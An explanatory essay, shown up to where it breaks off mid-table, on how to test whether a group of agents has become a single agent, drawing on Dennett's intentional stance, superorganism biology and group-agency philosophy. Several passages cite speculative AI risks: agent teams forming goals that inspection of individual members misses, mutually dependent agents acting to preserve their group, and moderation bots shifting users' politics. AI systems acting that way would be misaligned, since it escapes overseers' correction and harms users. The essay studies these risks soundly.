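# Operational tests for when a system of many agents becomes one agent

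## What does it mean for many agents to become one?

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act on a goal that belongs to the group itself. People often attribute it to groups in everyday speech, saying that a country wants access to a port or that a company is pursuing a new strategy. Some philosophers take such statements literally. List (2021) holds that corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents. Biologists ask whether insect colonies are agents in a similar sense, and computer scientists have taken up the question because AI systems now often work in groups.

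The groups in question vary widely. In an ant colony, thousands of workers forage, tend the young and repair the nest without any ant giving orders. A committee of three people votes on proposals and issues decisions under its own name. In a market, buyers and sellers each pursue their own interests, and goods still reach people who will pay for them. The newest case is a team of AI coding agents, which are language-model programs that can edit files and run tests on their own. A manager agent splits a programming job into pieces, assigns them to the others and combines the results.

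An *agent* is a system whose goals explain its behaviour well, and which would act differently if its circumstances or goals changed. The *members* of a group are the lower-level agents that make it up. A *collective agent* is a group that itself meets a stated criterion for being an agent, so a colony may count as one under a biologist's criterion but not under a philosopher's. An *aggregate* is a set of agents with no group-level goal beyond those its members pursue separately. A *unified goal* is a single goal that explains a group's joint behaviour, including how that behaviour changes with circumstances.

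A unified goal is more than a goal that everybody happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses a case from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They all want to stay dry, and they even avoid bumping into one another, but they are not doing anything together. The members of a collective agent can also have different goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) mentions buyers and sellers, and flowering plants and their pollinators, as groups that someone might sensibly view as one agent although their members' objectives differ.

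### Coordination, intelligence and agency

People often confuse three properties of groups. Coordination means that the members' actions fit together. Collective intelligence means that the group does better at some task than its members do alone, and anyone measuring it must state whether they are comparing the group with its average member or its best one. Collective agency means that the group has a goal.

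A group can be coordinated or collectively intelligent without being an agent. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinated but have no joint goal. The average of many independent guesses at the number of beans in a jar is usually more accurate than most of the guesses, but it has no aims. A group can also act as an agent without being collectively intelligent, as when a committee pursues one policy persistently for years but does it less well than its ablest member would have. Agency without any coordination is harder to imagine. The coding team's high score on programming tasks is evidence of collective intelligence, but it doesn't establish whether the team has a goal.

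The literature does not keep to these terms. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats coordination, system-wide goals and collective intelligence as one problem of organisation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "collective intelligence" for a group with both new abilities and new goals, but distinguishes the two. It defines a behaviour as emergent when the whole exhibits it, no part exhibits it alone, and it is more than an accumulation of what the parts do. A termite colony can build a mound but a single termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent *capability*. The mound may also be an emergent *goal*, because modelling the colony as aiming at a mound may predict a good deal of what it does, whereas it would be odd to model a single termite that way.

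A finished mound shows only that the colony can build one. For evidence that the colony has the mound as a goal, someone could cut a hole in the wall and observe what the colony does.

The AI examples that Hammond and colleagues give need the same care. Their example of a collective capability is a narrow system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals. Together these could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Their example of a collective goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they shift the users' politics. That shift could be a side effect. It would look like a goal if the bots together brought the shift back on course after something had disrupted it.

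The distinction matters in practice because developers mostly test and correct AI systems one at a time. An agent can meet its own safety requirements and still harm the system around it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that prioritizes its own progress and takes too little account of the surrounding traffic. Developers worried about emergent capabilities can at least test the whole team on dangerous tasks, but emergent goals are harder to detect. Jørgensen and colleagues worry about a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member, so that inspecting the members one by one would miss it. Hammond and colleagues add that interpretability methods, which are used to try to infer a model's goals from its internal workings, might not work on groups. They also suggest that agents that come to depend on one another could act to preserve the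 group, even though no single agent shows any tendency to preserve itself. In early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The closest example was a swarm of simple building robots modelled on termites, and they called the whole subject speculative.

### The intentional stance

Much of the work on detecting group goals starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can take the *physical stance* and work from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. We can take the *design stance* and assume that the system will do what it is designed to do. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, treat the system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent rationally would.

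Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates the gain with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on; if two are on, it stays as it is; otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid without error. But the cells could in principle be arranged to work as an enormous chess computer, and an observer who notices this can skip the calculation and predict its move by asking which is best for white. The shortcut saves working out trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, but it sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine.

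Dennett uses data compression to decide whether the chess player is really there. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if the sender lists every dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description. With enough noise, the bars are no longer a real pattern by this definition, even though the same program printed them.

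Groups need a stricter comparison than dots do. Ants behave in orderly ways, so it is easy to describe them more briefly than by listing everything each one did. A description that gives the group a goal should therefore be compared with one that uses the members' own goals. In Searle's park, "each person wants to stay dry" is already short and accurate, so attributing a desire to the crowd would add nothing.

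### Kulveit's hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, applies the intentional stance to groups. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he proposes calling a collective an agent when it makes sense to model it as one. By that standard, an ant colony and a corporation probably qualify, and a crowd in a shopping mall does not. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he puts the criterion differently, telling Filan that an agent is a system with a short and efficient description in the intentional stance. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat would be.

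Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory answer yet to what separates a real superagent from agents that merely spend time together. What he wants is a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and he sets three requirements for it:

- Groups and members must be the same type of object, so that the theory applies again one level up. Social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, falls short here. Voters go in and something like a contract comes out, and a contract cannot be a voter in the next round.
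- The theory must be rich enough for real situations, including conflict between levels. Kulveit's example is a cult that gains agency at its members' expense. The members approve of what they do, so a comparison of their preferences with the cult's finds perfect agreement and misses the problem.
- The objects must represent intentionality, meaning goals and beliefs. Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant that splits a situation into an agent's options and its environment's, describe actions well but have no place for a statement such as "the company wants its employees to be more loyal".

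In a comment on Kulveit's post, Vanessa Kosoy offers a toy model that meets at least the first requirement. A decision shows intent if some belief, together with some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), makes it strictly better than every alternative. The same definition applies to one player or to a pair whose joint choice counts as a single decision. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both flip. The pair's expected utility is then ¼[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)]. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of the four outcomes. No utility function therefore makes the double flip strictly better than every alternative, and the pair has no collective intent. Each player may still have intent individually, because flipping is strictly better than choosing heads or tails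 for someone who wants the results to differ and expects the other player to copy any definite choice.

If both choose heads outright, the pair passes, because their choice is optimal when HH has value 1 and everything else has value 0. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic, and its main weakness as a test seems to be that two strangers who each happened to say "heads" would also pass. A single joint choice is too little evidence, so the observer needs to see how the choice changes with circumstances.

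### Is usefulness enough?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to inferring agency from outward behaviour alone. They argue that behaviour then becomes the definition of agency, and a mimic counts as an agent. They want agency to be an objective feature of the system, and they propose as a necessary condition that the system's own activity must change the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, however well it holds the temperature.

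Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an observer must make four choices before measuring agency: the system's boundary, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. If those choices are loose enough, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees. Kagan and colleagues reply that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective.

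Dennett's view falls between them, since the patterns he describes exist whether or not anyone spots them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* makes the related point that how well the stance models a system is objective for a given observer. The real disagreement is about systems that behave alike but differ inside. Suppose the three committee members secretly take instructions by phone from one outsider. Their minutes would look like those of a committee with a very steady goal, but if someone cut the phone line, the difference may well show up in the votes. Kagan and colleagues themselves point out that the best poker player can lose to bad cards, and that skill depends on what would have happened with other cards. This is a stronger objection to relying on observation alone than to using behavioural evidence, because a tester who intervenes can see how the system behaves under other conditions.

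A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* raises an objection that is harder to answer. If agency just is predictability from the intentional stance, then agency cannot explain why a system would stay predictable in a new situation. A good record in familiar conditions therefore supports forecasts only for similar conditions, but arguments about AI risk usually concern unfamiliar ones.

The other comes from *Representation and Agency*, where Shea argues that accounts based on real inner representations of goals need an extra condition, coherence. An agent must trade its goals off against each other in a fairly stable way, or its actions undermine one another. Behavioural accounts don't need to add this condition, because they already rely on a coherent pattern of behaviour as evidence. In the coding team, the manager's text file of instructions is a real representation of a goal. But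 if one coder adds a cache to speed the program up and another removes it to simplify the code, the file explains little of what the team does.

### What makes a test operational

An operational test is a procedure that specifies what to observe, what to compare it with, and which result counts as evidence for or against a collective agent. It should also list the known ways it can fail.

Suppose the coding team's job is to make a web shop's checkout page load faster. Halfway through, a tester disables a software library that the plan relied on, tells only one coder, and observes how the other agents change their work. For comparison, the tester also runs the same agents with the same individual instructions, but with no manager and no messages between them. If the individual instructions predict the changes as well as the overall goal does, that is evidence against the team being one agent.

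Such a test can wrongly find an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value, so the tester must write the goal down beforehand, and that goal must rule out some behaviour. The goal should also cover more than one sort of event. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise look unrelated, and *Five elements of group agency* (2023) likewise says a group agent should pursue its goals across varied scenarios. A tester could also mistake copies of one AI model for a group agent, because their common training may make them act alike even without a group goal. Conversely, the test can miss an agent if the environment blocks the group from acting, or if the tester's boundary around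 the group leaves out a part, such as the human who reviews the code.

Whether a system counts as one agent can depend on whether the test compares descriptions by accuracy alone or favours shorter ones. When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises, drinkers cut back and growers elsewhere plant more, as if one agent were managing the shortage. We can already predict each step from the traders' separate interests, so a test of accuracy alone would classify the market as an aggregate. A test that favours short descriptions might classify it as an agent, because "the market is economising on coffee" is much shorter than an account of every trader.

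### Degrees and levels

On the predictive reading, a system can be one agent to a greater or lesser degree. A group goal can predict behaviour loosely or closely. Jørgensen and colleagues measure this by changing the members' preferences and calculating how much a model that treats each group as one agent reduces prediction error compared with a baseline that always predicts no effect. A group goal can also hold over a narrow or a wide range of situations. The coding team might act as one agent while its manager is running and as separate coders when the manager stops.

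Agents can exist at several levels at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and budgets for few, and both get rich. There may be no grounds for calling either pattern wrong. Likewise, an ant and its colony can both be agents, so showing that one is an agent does not show that the other isn't.

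The levels can also affect each other. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit contrasts a cult, which reduces its members' agency, with a well-functioning family, which leaves its members more able to pursue their own ends. He raises the possibility that companies and states will gradually move their thinking from people to AI systems and remain agents throughout, while the people in them lose influence. A test applied only to the company could give the same result before and after such a change.

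## When do biologists count a colony as a single organism?

Biologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether an insect colony is one organism or many. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to an animal's body, with the queen as the egg and the castes as the tissues. He saw no purpose in the colony beyond keeping itself going until it produced more colonies. He called such a colony a *superorganism*. The idea fell out of favour in the 1960s, when biologists began to prefer explanations in terms of genes and kin. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived it in 1989 (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019, *Revising the Superorganism*).

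Biologists now study this question as part of *major transitions*, evolutionary changes in which formerly independent units become parts of a new individual. Animals descend from cells that once lived alone, and some insect colonies may have gone through a similar change. A criterion for when a transition is complete would also be a criterion for when many agents have become one, at least among things that reproduce. Biologists have several such criteria, which classify some real groups differently.

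### Dependence and conflict

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for counting a colony as a single organism. First, its members must depend on each other, so that units which once reproduced on their own can now do so only as part of the group. Second, there must be so little conflict within the group that we can treat it as a single individual maximising its own reproduction.

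An observer can test for dependence by asking what would happen if the group broke up. Higher termites could not reproduce, because the queen has lost the ability to feed and rear her young and the workers have lost the ability to produce any. Only dependence on other members of the group counts. A male lion needs lionesses to mate with and zebras to eat, but West and colleagues would ask only whether the cells in his body need one another.

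Their verdicts on some well-known groups are these:

| Group | Mutually dependent? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* stingless bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

Social aphid colonies don't count as single organisms because the breeding females can still reproduce without their soldiers. Slime mould cells can live separately for many generations. They gather into one body only in harsh conditions, and some cheat when they gather.

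### Relatedness and policing

In this literature, conflict means a conflict of evolutionary interests, which need not involve fighting. Biologists predict it mainly from *relatedness*, which *The purpose of adaptation* defines as the statistical association between the heritable characters of two social partners. Relatedness is 1 between clones and, in most animals, 0.5 between parent and offspring or between full siblings. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours costly help when rB − C > 0, where r is relatedness, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring.

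Members can satisfy Hamilton's rule and still be in conflict. Suppose a young insect can either leave and produce one offspring, or stay and help her mother raise extra young. If the young are her full siblings, they are worth as much to her as her own offspring, so she does better by staying whenever she adds more than one, which is also when staying makes the family larger. If they are half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25, she does better by staying only when she adds more than two. If she could add one and a half, staying would be better for the family but leaving would be better for her. West and colleagues conclude that a bigger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness. It may make helping worthwhile for members, but it doesn't make their interests the same. Helper castes in insects have evolved only where mothers mated with one male for life or reproduced asexually.

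In ants, bees and wasps, males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker who never mates can still have sons. She is related by 0.5 to her own son, by 0.375 to a full sister's son and by 0.25 to a brother. If the queen has mated only once, more copies of the workers' genes reach the next generation when the colony raises workers' sons instead of the queen's.

Honeybee queens mate with many males, which reverses this preference. Most of the workers are then half-sisters, and a half-sister's son is related to a worker by only 0.125. If n males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.125 + 0.25/n. With ten fathers the average is 0.15, well below the 0.25 for a brother. Each worker would still gain by raising her own sons, but she also gains by destroying the eggs that other workers lay, which biologists call *policing*. According to West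 and colleagues, policing in honeybees is so efficient that natural selection effectively favours workers that don't try to reproduce.

In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) distinguishes potential conflict, in which members would benefit most from different outcomes, from actual conflict, in which the disagreement has physical effects such as fighting or egg-eating. Honeybee workers have plenty of potential conflict over who produces the colony's males, but policing leaves them little to gain from acting on it.

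*Melipona* bees show how uncontrolled conflict can harm a colony. West and colleagues report that 5–14% of individuals compete to become queens, which they call wasteful. A larva that becomes a queen can have offspring related to her by 0.5. If she becomes a worker and a sister becomes queen instead, she gets nieces and nephews who are less related to her. Each surplus queen means one fewer worker, so the percentage measures the conflict in lost workers.

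Counting acts of policing is less informative. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) modelled groups of full and half siblings in which competition and policing affect each other. Higher relatedness strengthened selection for policing, but so did stronger competition, so the less related groups could end up with more costly policing. Frequent egg-eating by workers may therefore indicate either effective control or strong competition.

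### Cooperation and conflict as separate measurements

In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose defining an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts. They argue that many traditional requirements are unnecessary, such as that the parts touch one another, be closely related or belong to the same species. An aphid and the bacteria in its cells can be one organism by this definition, because the bacteria supply amino acids that the aphid needs and can reproduce only along with it.

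In their slides for a talk, *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann put groups on a chart with cooperation on one axis and conflict on the other. They classify groups with high cooperation and low conflict as organisms. Groups high in both are "societies", groups low in both are "simple groups", and groups with low cooperation and high conflict are "competitors". Honeybee colonies are organisms on this chart, and human cities are societies. A clone of ordinary aphids is a simple group, since its members have no reason to fight but do little for one another.

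The axes record actual cooperation and conflict, so relatedness and shared reproduction help explain a group's position on the chart but do not determine it. That is why the chart and the table above classify social aphids differently. Queller and Strassmann count them as a superorganism with disconnected parts because they cooperate and seldom conflict, whereas West and colleagues exclude them because the aphids could manage alone.

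Two species can look integrated and interact in many ways without forming a single organism. The isopod *Cymothoa exigua*, a small crustacean, damages a fish's tongue until it withers, then attaches itself to the stump and seems to serve as a replacement. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) reviewed the evidence on whether the two work together. Isopods cause tissue damage, anaemia and slow growth in farmed fish, and wild fish that carry them also grow less, so the pair is a host and a parasite. Malaria parasites also interact with their hosts in many ways, but parasite and host are each adapted to thwart the other.

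In *The social organism* (2010), Queller and Strassmann add the condition that no larger group containing the organism may be as unified as the organism itself. Without this condition, a liver would qualify as an organism because its cells cooperate almost perfectly. The condition excludes the liver because the cells of the whole body also cooperate almost perfectly, which makes the body the organism. Anyone testing a cooperative group must therefore also examine the larger groups it belongs to. The idea goes back to a book review, quoted in *David Queller on individuality*, in which Queller argued that anyone who finds "all cooperation and no conflict" at a level above the supposed organism should conclude that the higher level is the organism.

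The condition helps identify the level at which evolution has bundled adaptations. It works less well for agents than for organisms, because an ant and its colony can both be agents.

### Selection between and within groups

Gardner and Grafen want to know when evolution will shape a group as if the group had a goal. They start from the *Price equation*, named after George Price, which splits evolutionary change into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them:

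w̄ × Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Here p is how common a heritable trait is, Δp is its change in one generation, and w̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to be high together. The first term compares groups, using the covariance between a group's average number of offspring, wᵢ, and how common the trait is in that group, pᵢ. The second term compares members within each group and averages the result over the groups.

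In an invented population of two equally large groups, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are cooperators. Each individual has 2 offspring plus 5 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 1 if it is a cooperator.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 |
| Average offspring | 5.2 | 2.8 |

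Across both groups, half the individuals are cooperators and the average number of offspring is 4. Group A's share of cooperators is 0.3 above the mean and its average number of offspring is 1.2 above, while group B is below both means by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each group, cooperators have one offspring fewer than the other members. The covariance is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 × 5.2 = −0.16 in group A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 2.8 = −0.16 in group B, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20. Dividing this by the average of 4 offspring gives a change of 0.05, so the share of cooperators rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

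The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to about 77% in A and from 20% to about 14% in B. Their overall share rises only because group A has so many more offspring.

As Canciani and colleagues describe it, Wilson and Sober's standard is that selection between groups must be stronger than selection within them. These two groups pass, since 0.36 is more than 0.16. Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) requires the within-group term to be zero, which is a much stricter standard. The looser standard calls for caution, partly because the between-group term can be positive even when the members don't interact. If some groups happen to contain more sharp-eyed animals, and sharp-eyed animals have more young, part of the selection for eyesight will be between groups.

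The within-group term can be made zero in two ways, by making the groups clonal or by fully repressing competition within them. Members of a clonal group do not differ genetically, so selection cannot favor one over another. In the example, one group would consist entirely of cooperators with 6 offspring each, and the other entirely of non-cooperators with 2 each. The between-group term would then be 1, and the share of cooperators would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Full repression of competition keeps the 80/20 mixture but gives all members of a group the same expected number of offspring, 5.2 in A and 2.8 in B. The between-group term stays at 0.36, and the share of cooperators rises to 0.59.

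Gardner and Grafen then compare this genetic model with the mathematics of optimisation. They describe each group as an agent that chooses among possible group characteristics to have as many offspring as possible. A group can be an agent in this sense however well or badly it does. They look for six links between the two descriptions. For example, if every group is doing as well as it can, no new genetic variant should be able to spread, and if all are doing equally badly, some variant should. All six links hold for clonal groups. Only four hold under full repression, because an improvement may need several different variants in one group and nothing guarantees that they will come together. None holds when members differ genetically and can compete.

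Gardner and Grafen concede that no real species meets the standard perfectly. They recommend using it where within-group selection is negligible, as in honeybees for most traits. They add that policing and high relatedness have to exist before the group can evolve as a unit. Policing is therefore a cause of the colony's unity, and its origin has to be explained by what individual workers gained.

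Their model had no permanent division between queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) adds one queen per colony and sterile workers. All six links then hold, whether the genes of the queen, the workers or both control the colony's traits. The workers' genes must be related to the queen's, however slightly, or evolution cannot act on what the workers contribute. But biologists have found complete reproductive monopoly by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers lay eggs or a second queen breeds, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. For almost every real colony, biologists must therefore decide how much departure from the mathematical ideal to tolerate.

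Research on social spiders shows why it helps to compare explicit models. Earlier researchers had explained the level of aggression in *Anelosimus studiosus* colonies as a group adaptation. *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* (Biernaskie and Foster, 2016) presents models that include competition among the spiders inside each colony, and these fit the data strikingly well. Aggression seems to be mainly a selfish way to win resources, even though it makes the colony forage less efficiently or raises its risk of dying out. Selection between colonies does affect how aggressive the spiders are, but that doesn't mean they are aggressive for the colony's benefit.

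### Irreversible castes

In a 2022 book that Bourke summarises, the biologist Jacobus Boomsma dates the origin of a superorganism to the point at which workers become irreversibly committed to helping. Their role as workers is set before adulthood and they can never mate, though in bees, ants and wasps they may still lay male eggs. The colony must also receive no new genes after the founding pair has mated. To test for this, an observer would examine how larvae develop, whether workers can mate and whether outsiders ever father young.

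Boomsma argues that conflict has little to do with whether a colony becomes an organism. Because the founding pair mate only with each other for life, a young worker is as closely related to her siblings as to any offspring of her own, so there is no conflict to resolve when the worker caste first evolves. Policing evolves later and only refines the existing organization. Colony members may disagree over how to divide resources, for instance between sons and daughters, but these conflicts don't reduce the colony's ability to acquire them.

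Bourke accepts the equality but thinks it covers only one of the decisions a young worker faces. She might also mate and replace the queen. She would then exchange siblings for offspring, and she is related to both by 0.5. But the old queen would exchange offspring (0.5) for grandoffspring (0.25), and the other workers would exchange siblings for nieces and nephews. He adds that bumblebee workers still have the organ for storing sperm, which suggests to him that commitment may have evolved gradually. As for resources, the prospect of laying eggs can make workers do less of the colony's work, and in some species workers kill their mother.

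Much of this dispute is about how superorganisms began, and an observer can classify a living colony without settling that question. But permanent castes are weaker evidence of a common goal than they look. Gardner and Grafen argue that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group can be a superorganism without sterile workers, and sterile workers may still conflict with the queen over how many sons and daughters to raise.

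### One colony at different times

A single classification for a species can also hide a lot of variation. Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues argue in *Contextual organismality* (2016) that a group's levels of cooperation and conflict change with its circumstances. When a honeybee colony reproduces, the rival young queens fight to the death. Once one has won, the colony returns to very high cooperation and low conflict. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* hunt bacteria separately when food is plentiful. When they starve, they gather into a slug, and some die forming a stalk that lifts the others up to disperse.

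Unity can also vary between activities. West and colleagues mention the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies behave as single units in foraging and refuse disposal, while queen and workers are in clear conflict over the sex ratio of the offspring. An observer could therefore count a colony as one organism from its foraging but as at least two parties from its sex ratio.

The criteria are still useful, but researchers have to report when they looked and at what. Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the most integrated organisms vary least with context. If so, a record of how far a group moves on the chart would be a better measurement than its position on one day.

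### How the colony is organised

A group without internal conflict may also still be unable to do anything together. Members of an ordinary aphid clone have a relatedness of 1, so there is no selection among them. This is the ideal case for Gardner and Grafen, but Queller and Strassmann chart the clone as a simple group. Gardner and Grafen's theory predicts what could evolve from such aphids, but not whether it has evolved.

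Canciani and colleagues therefore want to make the colony's organisation central again. Most researchers explain that organisation by *self-organisation*, in which insects create order by responding to local conditions, without central control. In some ants of the genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. A colony with too many soldiers therefore produces fewer, and one that has lost some produces more. After a few generations of workers, the ratio returns to its best value. Something similar happened in an experiment with simple robots that followed a few rules for picking up and putting down frisbees. The robots sorted two kinds of frisbee and gathered one kind into a cluster.

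Canciani and colleagues argue that honeybee colonies have a further layer of organisation that regulates these local processes. Workers' hormones and glands change as they age and move from nursing the brood to building comb and processing nectar, and finally to foraging. Workers also influence which larvae become queens by supplying royal jelly. In the researchers' view, this regulation belongs to the colony as a whole, so the colony can be said to control its members. It is harder to establish whether this is a separate layer or only more self-organisation, because the same chemical signals pass between individual bees in both descriptions.

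An observer can test whether a colony corrects disturbances without a pedigree or a theory of how the colony evolved. For example, someone can remove half the soldiers from a *Pheidole* nest and measure whether the ratio of soldiers to other workers recovers, or cut a hole in a termite mound and see whether the colony repairs it. Recovery shows that the colony corrects the disturbance now, but it may require only one chemical signal. The evolutionary criteria help explain whose interests the correction serves.

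### Are human societies making the transition?

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that humanity is in the middle of a major transition driven by culture and technology. He tracks three quantities over the last 12,000 years. The first is size, measured as the population of the largest political unit. It grew from hundreds in hunter-gatherer tribes to about 40,000 in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, at least 17 million in the first Persian empire, and over a billion in China by 1982. The second is specialisation. Palaeolithic groups had perhaps two to four roles, the first city-states had more than ten occupations, and a current American list has 5,412. The third is inseparability, meaning that individuals or small groups cannot break away and survive entirely by themselves. Carmel thinks it has been nearly complete since the first city-states.

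In earlier work, Carmel and his colleagues had found similar changes in the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies. He also reports several objections, including that people are far more flexible and self-aware than cells or ants, compete with one another, and have loyalties to many groups at once. He presents the transition as a hypothesis and says it needs a detailed theoretical basis and more tests.

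Carmel's data don't settle the main disagreement, because none of his three quantities measures conflict. Specialists in a city may be unable to survive apart and still work against each other, and this is how Queller and Strassmann classify human cities. West and colleagues argue that humans also fail the test of dependence. They and Carmel may disagree partly because they define dependence differently. Carmel asks whether a small group could live in complete isolation, while West and colleagues ask whether people could still reproduce if the group broke up.

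The measurements also have weaknesses. Carmel records only new high points and leaves out collapses, so his line for size could never have gone down. He also says that there are no data to quantify inseparability in the distant past, and he infers largely from specialisation that it is nearly complete. The enormous growth in size and occupations is good evidence that societies have become more complex, but much weaker evidence that any of them has become an individual. Another difficulty is that the same person can belong to a company, a church and a state, which are all candidates but have different interests.

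### Which criteria apply to groups that do not breed?

Committees and companies do not have offspring or pass on genes, so some of these criteria cannot apply to them as they stand. Gardner and Grafen's criterion has the most requirements, since the Price equation cannot be used without a heritable trait and a count of offspring. Boomsma's criterion also depends on reproduction, since it concerns who can mate and which genes enter the colony. West and colleagues define both dependence and conflict in terms of reproduction. One could ask instead whether the members of a programming team could finish their work if the team broke up, but that would be a new criterion and would need its own evidence.

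Queller and Strassmann's chart is the easiest to apply to systems that don't reproduce. They call their definition "atheoretical" because it describes how the parts behave and leaves the explanation to evolutionary theory. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* notes that the definition doesn't depend on how the parts are inherited. The condition that no higher level may be equally unified can also be applied without reproduction. So can experiments on how a group recovers from a disturbance, and tests of whether a colony's choices are consistent or of what information its parts carry jointly.

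An observer still needs a measure of benefit and harm to replace offspring. For a committee, it would presumably be what each member wants. The observer must find this out separately from the votes, because three members who always vote together might have the same interests, or two of them might be afraid of the third. Common origin doesn't guarantee common interests either, since copies of an AI model could have conflicting instructions even if they resemble clones.

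Control of conflict can be studied in the same way. A company that divides its profits equally among the staff has not fully repressed competition, even though nobody can earn more than a colleague. Someone who works less receives the same pay and saves the effort, just as the non-cooperators in the example avoided the cost of 1. To remove the conflict, the company would also have to equalise effort, or make sure that shirking gains nothing, as honeybee workers do when they eat each other's eggs.

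## When does a committee or company hold views and goals of its own?

A company has forecasts, policies and plans, and outsiders expect it to stick to them. Philosophers of group agency therefore identify collective agents by what groups believe and want, whereas biologists mostly look at what members gain from staying together. Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed the philosophical theory furthest.

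### Three conditions for an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs, and states that motivate it, which function as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit treat the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so an agent needs nothing else, such as consciousness.

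A committee's findings can serve as its beliefs and its terms of reference as its goals, but it also needs a way to reach joint findings. *Collective Wisdom* suggests that a central bank's monetary policy committee might qualify, because it has a procedure for issuing joint judgments.

The conditions must also hold as circumstances change. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit imagines a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table. It counts as an agent because it adjusts to each bottle's size, shape and position. A sunflower follows the sun, but it adapts to too little variation to count as an agent. Pettit applies the same standard to people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together for a common goal, but nothing in the way they are organised determines what they would have done if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been stuck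 on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, and these procedures survive changes of staff.

Members don't have to share the group's goals. Pettit requires only that they knowingly play their parts, so someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still helps make up the company. He thinks this knowing participation separates human groups from ant colonies, where the members contribute more or less mechanically. List adds that members may disagree deeply about the group's direction, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

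List's argument that group agents are real rests on the same proviso. Economists model firms as rational actors, and some theorists of international relations model states that way. If we cannot explain a firm's behaviour without attributing goals to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them, just as we have reason to believe in gravity. He differs from Dennett in treating successful prediction from the intentional stance as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, rather than as what makes it an agent. An observer who agrees with List will also want to know how the group forms its views.

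### The discursive dilemma

A group that forms its views by voting can end up contradicting itself. Suppose a committee of three will promote a candidate only if she has enough experience (p) and would work well with her colleagues (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
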